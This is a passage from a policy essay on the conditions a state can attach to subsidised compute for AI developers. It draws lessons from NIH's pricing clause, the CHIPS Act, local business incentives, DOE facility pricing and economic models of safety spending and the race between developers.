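The new category accounts for about 90% of the increase between the first two periods. Standard agreements rose by 28%, but by 2002–07 they had fallen almost to their old level, even though NIH hadn't brought back the clause. Their number has also changed a lot for other reasons, falling from 93 in 2017 to 63 in 2018.

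Love also adjusts for the growth in NIH's budget. NIH signed 3.3 standard agreements per billion dollars of budget while the clause applied and 2.7 in the six years afterwards. This comparison is weaker because most of NIH's budget pays for research at universities, so it is a poor measure of how much NIH's own laboratories had to offer companies.

Love considers the materials agreements much like the transfer agreements that NIH already used for research materials, but some of them may have been a real gain. Some NIH scientists had complained that the clause made companies reluctant to supply materials at all, and dropping it may have changed the companies' minds. Measuring the gain would require knowing how many of the older transfer agreements the new ones replaced.

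The critics have a better argument from the years before 1990. The number of agreements had at least doubled every year since 1986, from 4 to 10, 20 and 42, and this growth stopped when the clause was introduced. But the law that authorised the agreements dates from 1986, and new programmes often grow quickly before levelling off. NIH's own panel reported no decline after 1990, though it said growth might have slowed or the mix of agreements might have changed.

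The count can also miss important refusals, and one of these might matter more than ten routine agreements. One NIH scientist told the panel that he couldn't get a company's compound for research on safer epilepsy drugs, although the panel wasn't sure the pricing clause was the reason.

This is good evidence that a vague condition put off some companies, but poor evidence that it caused a collapse. It is also a reason to estimate K from what a company fears when it signs. A compute contract that demands "reasonable" safety measures could cause the same trouble. Some panelists wanted to limit the clause to drugs with no effective substitute, and many preferred asking companies for a plan to make drugs accessible. In 2024 NIH proposed requiring such plans from its licence holders (Love, 2024, *KEI Comments on NIH Proposal to Require License Holders to Provide Access*). A ministry could similarly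 keep its strictest terms for very capable models and let developers propose how to meet them.

NIH had good reason to concede, because its panel ranked scientific discovery and the quick development of treatments above access to the resulting products, and ranked royalties last.

The comparison with compute fails in one respect, because NIH offered access to particular scientists and inventions that had no market price, whereas a developer can ask several cloud companies for a quote. A company that refused NIH might have had no equivalent collaborator, so its refusal suggests a stronger objection than a developer's refusal of compute that it could rent elsewhere.

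### The CHIPS Act's conditions

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to help companies build or expand chip factories in the United States. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, ran the programme. Companies seeking more than $150 million had to include childcare plans in their applications (Barr, 2023, *Commerce Department requiring proposal for child care as part of CHIPS funding*, ABC News). NIST required companies that received more than $150 million to share part of any returns that exceeded their forecasts by an agreed margin (NIST, 2023, *Protecting U.S. Taxpayers*). It also favoured companies that promised not to buy back their own shares.

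CHIPS Act recipients couldn't invest in most chip manufacturing in China and other "countries of concern" for ten years, and the Commerce Department could take back the whole award if they did. According to ChinaTalk, China hawks in Congress feared that grants for American factories would free up companies' own money for expansion in China. Free compute creates the same problem, because a developer that trains one model on the state's chips can use its own chips for work the conditions don't cover.

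Some of these terms cost less than they seem to. If a company provides childcare for 1,000 children at $15,000 a year each, it spends $150 million over ten years, about 3% of the $4.7 billion that Samsung received. Profit sharing costs the company nothing unless the factory does unusually well. If there is a 20% chance that returns exceed the agreed level by $2 billion, and the government takes half of the excess, the expected cost is $200 million.

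Profit sharing also discourages companies from understating their expected profits to get a larger grant. A chipmaker that forecasts low profits has to share more of its real profits later. A compute contract could work the same way. A developer might get a larger subsidy by claiming that open weights would ruin its sales, but it would owe part of the money back if sales held up.

### Who took part, and was it slow?

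By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The recipients included Intel, TSMC, Samsung, Micron, SK hynix, Texas Instruments and GlobalFoundries. Another 12 companies had signed preliminary agreements but had no final award on record by June 2026. Those agreements were worth up to $1.6 billion in total, nearly half of it for Wolfspeed.

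The Congressional Research Service names no company that withdrew because of the conditions. Some of the 12 may have lost interest, but others may have failed the department's checks or still be waiting. These figures also leave out companies that never applied.

Samsung's award gives an upper limit on what the conditions can have cost. Its preliminary terms offered up to $6.4 billion towards an investment of more than $40 billion, or about 16%, according to the National Governors Association's *CHIPS AND SCIENCE ACT*. The final award was $4.7 billion towards $37 billion, or 12.8%, and Samsung still signed. If Samsung chose freely, it expected friction and conditions to cost less than 12.8% of the investment, and they may have cost far less.

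Samsung could have refused the grant and still claimed the CHIPS Act's 25% tax credit for investment in chip factories, which Congress later raised to 35%. At 25%, a $37 billion investment would earn a credit of up to $9.3 billion, about twice the grant. The credit didn't require a childcare plan or profit sharing. It did have its own ten-year rule on expansion in China, so the grant's China condition added little to K for a company that was going to claim the credit anyway.

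Critics say the programme had too many conditions, which slowed it down. Applications opened in February 2023, but the department didn't sign its first preliminary agreement until December or announce its first final award until September 2024. One applicant complained that year that the process had "taken much longer and been more complicated than expected". TSMC gave uncertainty about the funding as one reason for delaying its second Arizona factory, and Samsung also delayed production in Texas. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could speed up future awards by asking for less, but that this would mean sacrificing some accountability and progress on other public goals.

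But the delays had other causes. TSMC said it couldn't find enough skilled workers for its first Arizona factory, Intel cited weak demand when it postponed its Ohio plant, and Micron needed an environmental review because it planned to fill in more than 200 acres of wetland. NIST also wanted to pay only the minimum needed to secure each investment, so its officials had to study every company's finances, which would have taken time even without any questions about childcare.

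Defenders of the conditions can point out that most of the large manufacturers still took part. Both sides may be right, because slow awards add to friction while the conditions add to K. If a company has $5 billion tied up in a half-built factory and pays 8% a year for the money, waiting a year costs it $400 million. That is more than the childcare and profit sharing in the earlier examples combined but less than a tenth of Samsung's award, so a company could complain about the wait and still be right to accept.

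An AI developer would be less willing to wait than a chipmaker. A chip factory can run for decades, so a year's delay is a small fraction of its life, but a model that starts training a year late may be obsolete before it is finished. Officials who want to apply the CHIPS Act's conditions to compute offers would have to review applications much faster.

### When the state changes the deal

In March 2025 President Trump said he would renegotiate the awards. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the Senate that "4% or less" of a project's value was a more appropriate grant. At the time, the grants for only 2 of the 40 projects were at or below 5%. TSMC and Micron brought their grants below 4% by promising to invest more, without giving up any money, and Micron received another $275 million.

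The companies may have given up little by making these promises. A TSMC executive attributed faster work in Arizona to demand from AI customers, and a company that already wants to build more factories loses nothing by agreeing to build them. Apart from Intel, no other company with a final award had announced a change to its award or total investment by July 2026.

Intel's terms changed the most. In August 2025 it agreed to give the government a 9.9% stake in return for $8.9 billion, which earlier agreements had already promised it. The government released Intel from the construction milestones in its original contract and got the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel stopped owning at least 51% of its chip manufacturing business. Intel gave up shares but gained freedom over when and whether to build, so K could have risen or fallen.

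TARP and the CHIPS Act both show that a government may change its terms after a company has accepted them. This risk belongs in K, and its size depends on how hard it would be for the company to leave. A chipmaker can't move a half-built factory out of Ohio, but an AI developer can move its next training run to another cloud within months. A state would therefore find it harder to impose new terms on a developer than on a chipmaker, unless the state had already promised compute that the developer couldn't replace.

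Chipmakers also depended on the federal government in ways unrelated to the grants. Trump called tariffs on chips a better way than subsidies to get factories built, so the government might still have had power over a company that refused its money. Chipmakers' acceptance of the CHIPS conditions therefore doesn't show that an AI developer with less to fear from the government would accept similar ones.

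### Would the companies have built there anyway?

Samsung announced its Texas factory in November 2021, nine months before the CHIPS Act became law, but it may already have been counting on a subsidy. In a 2026 working paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, Erten and colleagues found that chip companies began hiring in anticipation of government funding as early as June 2021. But Samsung might have built the factory with only the tax credit, or without any subsidy.

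American states and cities offer companies smaller incentives, such as tax breaks and grants, to open, expand or keep operations there. *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (Bartik, 2018) reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies and concluded that these incentives probably change the decisions of between 2% and 25% of recipients, so at least three-quarters would probably have done much the same anyway.

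The estimates range widely because many of the studies are biased. In the Upjohn Institute's review, *How effective are local economic development incentives?*, the median of all the estimates was 12.7%. The median was 23.5% among studies that probably overstate the effect, zero among those that probably understate it, and 3.4% among those with no obvious bias.

The difference matters a great deal for public money. If a state gives $1 million to each of 100 companies, the cost of each decision it actually changes is:

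| Share of companies that changed their decision | Cost per changed decision |
|---|---|
| 2% | $50 million |
| 3.4% | $29 million |
| 12.7% | $7.9 million |
| 25% | $4 million |

Bartik found that the average incentive costs more than it is worth if the true share is 3.4%, and is slightly worthwhile at 12.7%.

In the acceptance test, the condition on such an incentive is the location. A company that would have chosen Ohio anyway has a K of zero and will accept almost any payment to go there. Most recipients in Bartik's review were probably in that position. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean that recipients would have met the condition without the incentive. AI contracts raise the same concern about additionality.

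His results also support the test's assumption that a company would carry out the same project without the state's help, at least for most companies that receive ordinary business incentives.

The assumption is less likely to hold for public compute. Bartik looked at incentives of typical size, and a company usually has many other reasons to choose a location, such as workers, customers and suppliers. When a government pays for 40% or all of a start-up's training run, the subsidy is much larger relative to the project's cost and may determine whether the model is built at all. For a frontier developer, a few million dollars of free GPU-hours would be much more like the tax breaks in Bartik's review.

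## Does acceptance deliver what the state paid for?

Developers most readily accept the conditions that least change what they do. If nearly every company signs a compute contract, the state may have strong leverage, or it may have asked for something the companies were already doing.

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, are each offered public compute worth $2 million to them after friction. The contract requires tests for dangerous capabilities. Alder already runs such tests on every model, so the condition costs it only $50,000 in paperwork. Birch runs none, and complying would cost it $3 million because it would have to hire specialists and hold back its next model. Alder signs and ends up $1.95 million better off, while Birch refuses. The ministry can announce that every developer it funds tests its models, but its offer has led to no new tests, only more paperwork for Alder.

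The state has a lot of leverage over Alder only because the condition is so weak. The state could require an outside team to repeat Alder's tests, which would cost Alder $1 million, and Alder would still sign.

### Paying for what developers already do

Additionality is economists' term for the part of a company's behaviour that wouldn't have happened without the offer. In Alder's case it is close to zero. Bartik's estimates suggest that the same is true of most companies that receive ordinary business incentives.

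A more generous offer doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 60 of 100 developers already run the tests, and the other 40 would face costs spread evenly between zero and $4 million. The state gives the same support to every developer that agrees to test.

| Support per developer | Developers that accept | Developers that start testing | Cost per developer that starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 70 | 10 | $7 million |
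| $2 million | 80 | 20 | $8 million |
| $4 million | 100 | 40 | $10 million |

At $1 million the acceptance rate is 70%, but only a tenth of the developers change what they do. Supporting only the 40 that don't test would save the state money, but it would penalise the careful developers, and some of them might stop testing in order to qualify next time. It is safer to ask for something that few applicants do yet, and to have each applicant show what tests it ran on its last two models, so that officials have a baseline.

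Project additionality, or whether a project needed the subsidy to go ahead, is a separate matter. INCITE (2024), a programme that gives researchers time on the US Department of Energy's largest supercomputers, is meant for projects that would not be possible or productive without such machines. That is a sensible test for science, but meeting it doesn't show that a safety condition changed anything. If a start-up could not have trained its model without public compute, the state has paid for a model that would not otherwise exist, as well as for tests that may make it safer.

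A ministry that ranks its applicants could measure additionality directly. INCITE's reviewers rank proposals, and historically only the top quarter to a third of new ones have won computing time. If a conditional compute programme also ranked applicants, researchers could compare developers just above and just below the cut-off two years later. If both groups tested their models equally often, the condition probably achieved little. With a few dozen applicants, the comparison would be rough but still better evidence than the number of signed contracts.

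### When breaking a promise pays

A condition that would change a developer's behaviour works only if the developer complies, and the state loses leverage as the developer uses the compute. In the earlier example of a $10 million run, the state covers $4 million, friction costs $1 million and the conditions cost another $1 million, so the developer expects to gain $2 million when it signs. Suppose the only condition is an outside evaluation of the finished model. Once the developer has trained the model, it has already received the whole subsidy, and skipping the evaluation would raise its gain to $3 million.

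Breaking the promise pays if

cost of the conditions still to come > chance that the state acts × what the developer then loses

To enforce the agreement, the state must discover the breach, decide to act on it and manage to collect. The table assumes a 20% chance of enforcement when officials have to find the breach themselves. The chance is 100% when the developer gets nothing more until it produces the evaluator's report.

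| Arrangement | Developer's loss if the state acts | Chance | Expected loss | Does breaking the promise pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute in advance, no penalty | Nothing | – | $0 | Yes |
| Repayment of the subsidy | $4 million | 20% | $0.8 million | Yes |
| Repayment and a $3 million penalty | $7 million | 20% | $1.4 million | No |
| Half the subsidy paid after the evaluation | $2 million | 100% | $2 million | No |
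| Two years of cheaper compute for running the model | $1.8 million | 100% | $1.8 million | No |

Here, the threat of repayment deters the developer only if the chance that the state acts is above 25%. It works worst on companies with little money. A start-up with $1.5 million left can't lose more than that, whatever the contract demands. Repayment also fails to deter companies for which the subsidy is small. The frontier developer in the earlier examples loses $156 million for each week it delays a release. If it had promised a delay in return for the European award, worth about $22 million, it would do better to repay the award with interest and release the model without delay.

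Canada's conditional awards put the burden of proof on the company. ISED may forgive an award if the company reaches agreed milestones, but a company that can't show it reached them owes the money, so officials don't have to catch companies that fall short.

If the state also subsidizes compute for running the finished model, it has something to withhold after training ends. This suits duties that continue after release, such as incident reports. The last row of the table assumes that running the model costs $3 million a year privately and that the state again covers 40% with 10% friction. This adds $2.4 million to the subsidy over two years, unless the state takes that money from its training support.

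A ban on future awards deters a company only if it expects to win one. With a 30% chance of an award worth $3 million, the ban costs it an expected $900,000, which is slightly less than it saves by skipping the evaluation.

### Releasing compute in stages

A state can also hand over the compute in instalments and stop if the developer breaks its promises. Whether this works depends on when each promise falls due. Suppose the $4 million subsidy comes in four equal parts, each worth $750,000 to the developer after friction. If the $1 million evaluation is due just before the last part, the developer would rather lose $750,000 than pay for it. If it is due before the third part, when $1.5 million is still to come, the developer complies. But the evaluators then see a half-trained model, and the finished one may have abilities that the earlier version lacked.

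Moving a half-finished run to another supplier can cost more than starting there would have. If the move would cost $800,000, losing even the last instalment would cost the developer $1.55 million, so it would pay for the $1 million evaluation instead. But the state could also threaten to cut off a run unless the developer meets demands it never agreed to. A cautious developer will include this risk in K unless the contract lists every test in advance.

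American supercomputer programmes already release time in stages. INCITE awards last one to three years, but holders of multi-year awards must apply for renewal each year, and reviewers check whether they met their milestones. INCITE has declined some renewals, often because a project had changed its scope or made too little progress. Researchers also submit quarterly reports, and the computing centres can reassign time from projects that use far too little of it. A related Energy Department programme, ALCC, will take back part of its users' unused hours on fixed dates in November 2026 and March 2027, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

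These programmes show that staged release is practical on large public machines. But they enforce scientific progress and efficient use, which the researchers mostly want anyway. Stopping a training run because the developer refused an audit would be harder. A ministry that has promised the country a national model would lose the model too, and it becomes more reluctant to stop the run the more compute it has put in. Korea's elimination rounds avoided part of this problem, because the state could drop a team and still have others.

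### A menu that prices secrecy

Users of the US Department of Energy's research facilities pay no access charge if they publish their results, and the full cost if they don't. *Pricing of Departmental Materials and Services* (2026), an order that the deputy secretary approved on August 5, sets the current terms. Full cost means direct and indirect costs plus a 1% administrative charge, which small American businesses don't pay. Facility managers may still charge users who publish for any extra costs their work causes. Facilities run by the department's nuclear weapons agency charge for their costs whether or not users publish.

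The free option can be valuable. INCITE expects to award between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours per project on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee. Each node has four MI250X chips, the type that Finland's LUMI uses. If node-hours are converted to H100-hours by peak speed and priced at $2.74 per H100-hour, an award is worth about $2 million to $8 million.

Suppose a run would cost $10 million privately, the department's full cost is $8 million and friction is $1 million. A developer then has three choices:

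- rent privately, for $10 million
- use the public machine and keep the results secret, for $9 million
- use it and publish, for $1 million plus whatever publication costs the company

The developer publishes if publication would cost it less than $8 million. Its choice reveals its estimate of that cost, so it doesn't have to persuade officials that publication would ruin it, and it gains nothing by exaggerating. The outside option still limits the price of secrecy. If the department's full cost were $12 million, a developer that wanted secrecy would rent privately, and it would publish only if publication cost it less than $9 million.

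In February 2026, the Department of Energy's *General Policy for Pricing and Charging for Materials and Services* (2026) proposed writing the rule into federal regulations. The department reasoned that researchers share published results without charge, which advances its scientific mission, whereas a third party owns proprietary results and might profit from them. As of July 20, the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Policy for Pricing and Charging for Materials and Services* (2026) still had no clause on user facilities. The August order governs the department and its contractors. Officials can revise it more easily than a regulation, and it replaced a version less than two years old.

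Berkeley Lab's *Using National User Facilities* allows laboratory staff to take part in research that users will publish but not in proprietary work. A company that pays in full can own its inventions and, with limited exceptions, keep its technical data secret, according to the Department of Energy's *Access to High Technology User Facilities at DOE National Laboratories*. But a form for proprietary computing at NERSC, the department's computing centre in California, required that the title and scope of the work be open to release (NERSC, 2016).

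The definition of disclosure matters a great deal for AI. Under INCITE's rules, a company can bring secret software or data and still qualify for free time, because only secret *results* make the use proprietary. The rules don't mention a trained model's weights, but the machine produces them, so a company that kept them secret would probably have to pay. Classified research counts as non-proprietary if researchers can publish it in a classified venue. A ministry could similarly count test results as disclosed if a developer shares them in confidence with a government institute.

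The menu has the same weakness as the contract Alder signed. University groups that always publish take the free option without changing their behaviour. That hardly matters to the department, whose aim is more science, but it would matter to a ministry that was paying for disclosure. Enforcement is also harder once the work is done. The DOE Office of Science's *Frequently Asked Questions* offers free access if the user *intends* to publish. OLCF's *Industry PI Agreement* (2024), which covers companies' projects on Frontier, asks for copies of publications and an acknowledgement, and requires users to reapply every year. A stronger rule would bill users the full cost if they had published nothing after two years.

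The department's facilities are also not supposed to compete with what private companies can supply. A government that offered ordinary rented chips on these terms would break that principle, but it could hardly improve on the developer's outside option without competing.

### Can cheaper compute make AI less safe?

Cheaper compute also affects how developers compete. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that race to build a powerful and possibly dangerous system. Each one buys compute and divides it between making its system perform well and making it safe:

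performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. "Safety" here means the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so a safety of 9 means a 90% chance that it doesn't.

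A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance:

chance of winning = own performance ÷ everyone's performance

The winner gets a prize worth 1, but only if nobody causes a disaster. If somebody does, every developer bears a cost.

When the developers are identical, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher compute price makes the outcome safer if and only if

θ > α/β

If a developer buys 1% more compute for both safety and performance, the extra safety compute raises safety by α%, but the extra performance lowers it by θβ%. The system becomes less safe overall if θβ > α, or equivalently if θ > α/β.

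For example, let α and β both be 0.5, so the dividing line is at θ = 1. If a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster doubles both kinds of compute, its chance falls to about 88% when θ is 1.5 and rises to about 91% when θ is 0.5. Whether a state helps or harms safety by subsidising compute for everyone therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured for frontier systems. Jensen and colleagues think a significant trade-off between safety and performance is probably the more likely case.

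A subsidy for one developer can do harm for a similar reason, because the developer uses some of its cheaper compute to race harder. Its rivals may also respond by reducing their safety work. Suppose two developers each have a performance of 10, and a subsidy lifts one of them to 12. The other's chance of winning drops from 50% to about 45%, and it can raise that chance again by moving compute from safety to performance.

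A very large subsidy leaves the subsidised developer with little reason to race. If it reaches a performance of 100 while its rival stays at 10, it has a 91% chance of winning, and improving its performance by another 10% would add less than one percentage point. The same improvement would have added more than two points when the developers were level. The leader also has a lot to lose from a disaster, so it spends its cheap compute on safety. In the model, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100% as one developer's price approaches zero, provided that a disaster harms the developers.

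That result depends on the prize having a fixed size. If a more capable system were also worth more, the leader would have a reason to keep improving performance, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their claim would then not strictly hold. A state would also have to accept one company's near-total dominance, which has dangers that the model leaves out.

Real subsidies are closer to the small kind. India, Shenzhen and Canada offer compute at roughly half price. In one comparison, a subsidy of that size was available and one developer turned compute into performance twice as well as the other. The safest policy was to subsidise nobody when the trade-off was steep. However, many recipients of the real subsidies are too small to take part in a race at the frontier.

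Giving the money to the more careful developer doesn't reliably help either. If it is only somewhat more careful than its rival, a subsidy can reduce overall safety, because the rival takes more risks to catch up. Weak conditions can therefore do harm as well as waste money. If Alder accepts a contract that Birch refuses, Alder gets cheaper compute without becoming any more careful, and Birch may take more risks.

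The equations were too complicated to solve exactly, so Jensen and colleagues had a computer find the developers' best responses to one another. They checked each claim at a finite number of parameter values, which means the results are patterns rather than proofs. Developers in the model also can't enter or leave the race. In reality, public compute might bring in a new competitor, or a large award to one company might lead others to give up.

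For a state that sets conditions, the model's largest gap is that it changes only the price of compute. Jensen and colleagues left to future work contracts that trade a discount for a promised level of safety. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, Jensen wrote that changing prices alone didn't seem "especially promising" and that a discount for passing a safety audit was "probably much better". That guess is reasonable, but the model doesn't test it.

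### Subsidies, audits and fines

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a newer model of payments for safety work itself. In it, one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The supplier and the businesses can each pay for safety training, which reduces errors like bad legal advice. The supplier may spend too little because, when it bargains over fees, it recovers only part of the value its safety work adds for the businesses.

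Tsoy compares several remedies. Audits that enforce a minimum standard can increase safety spending without a state subsidy, and so can larger fines for accidents. Both also reduce profits, so businesses might adopt AI more slowly, and a very strict standard might drive the supplier out of the market. Subsidies for safety work raise both safety spending and profits, but the public pays for them.

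In this model too, a minimum standard for the businesses changes nothing if they already exceed it. Subsidising the supplier can also achieve nothing. Suppose the businesses want 100 units of safety training in total, so they add 60 to the supplier's 40. If a subsidy persuades the supplier to provide 60, the businesses cut their own contribution to 40, and customers are no safer. To make customers safer in that situation, the state would have to subsidise the businesses instead.

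Jensen and colleagues find that subsidies can reduce safety and Tsoy finds that they increase it, but their models cover different subsidies. In Jensen's model, developers can use cheap compute to race, whereas Tsoy's subsidy lowers only the cost of safety work. Even if a state gives compute only for safety tests, a developer that had already budgeted $1 million for such tests could then spend that money on performance.

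Tsoy's findings don't settle what to do about the most dangerous systems. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, has only one supplier and so no race at the frontier, and assumes perfect enforcement. Nobody in the model skips an evaluation after using the compute, so audits and fines look better than they would in practice.

### Should a state attach conditions at all?

*Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*, from the American research group AI Now Institute, argues for strict conditions on public money. The institute first wants the government to repeal tax breaks and subsidies for AI companies, and then wants Congress to attach binding terms to any remaining federal support for data centres. It says these terms must not become an excuse for new subsidies. Companies would have to pay the full cost of their power supply, hire locally, report their water and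 energy use every month and limit executives' pay to $5 million. The proposed terms don't include safety tests on models.

AI Now wants conditions enforced through independent data instead of companies' own assurances, and through automatic repayment in proportion to the breach. Repeat offenders would lose their support, repay it with interest and become ineligible for more. The institute argues that many of the CHIPS Act's conditions were not legally binding and that officials rolled them back. Automatic penalties would help when a ministry is reluctant to punish a company it needs, and independent checks would make breaches more likely to be caught.

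Proportional repayment could make it profitable to skip an expensive condition if the contract weights all conditions equally. Suppose a developer must run four tests, one costing $700,000 and three costing $100,000 each, in return for a $4 million subsidy. If it is caught skipping the expensive test, it owes a quarter of the subsidy, or $1 million. With a 50% chance of getting caught, it expects to repay $500,000 and saves $700,000. The contract should weight the tests by what they cost or how much they matter.

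AI Now's proposal could give a government far more leverage than public compute does, because it covers tax breaks. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of equipment and deducts the whole cost from its taxable profits at once, as a 2025 law allows, instead of evenly over five years. At a 21% tax rate and 8% interest, the earlier deduction is worth about $290 million, compared with about $22 million for the European compute award. The company would accept conditions costing up to $290 million to keep the tax break. But the tax break goes to whoever buys the equipment, often a cloud company rather than the developer whose models the government wants to test.

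The argument for few conditions is that leverage is limited and each condition uses some of it. In the $10 million run, the subsidy after friction is worth $3 million. If hiring, energy and reporting terms cost the developer $2.5 million, only $500,000 is left for safety, too little to pay for a serious evaluation. Even someone who supports every item on AI Now's list might therefore leave most of them out of a compute contract. Long lists also take longer to negotiate and check. But a contract with no conditions gives away the state's leverage and may still speed up a race.

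Supporters of direct regulation can point out that a law applies to Birch as well as Alder. It needs no subsidy, and a company can't escape it by renting chips elsewhere in the same country. This argument is strongest for the largest developers, which have little need for public compute. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, October 2026) reported that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia were contributing AI tools and compute credits to a consortium for the US government's science programme. Offering these companies public compute is therefore unlikely to change their behaviour.

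But a law also has to make compliance cheaper than disobedience. A maximum fine of $1 million, like California's, wouldn't persuade Birch to spend $3 million on tests if the fine were all it risked. A legislature may also be unwilling to require something that nobody has tried, such as giving evaluators access to a model during training. A ministry could put that requirement into a few compute contracts first and find out how long the evaluations take, what they cost and whether they uncover anything. Even Alder would be a useful volunteer for this trial, as long as the state asked it to do something new.
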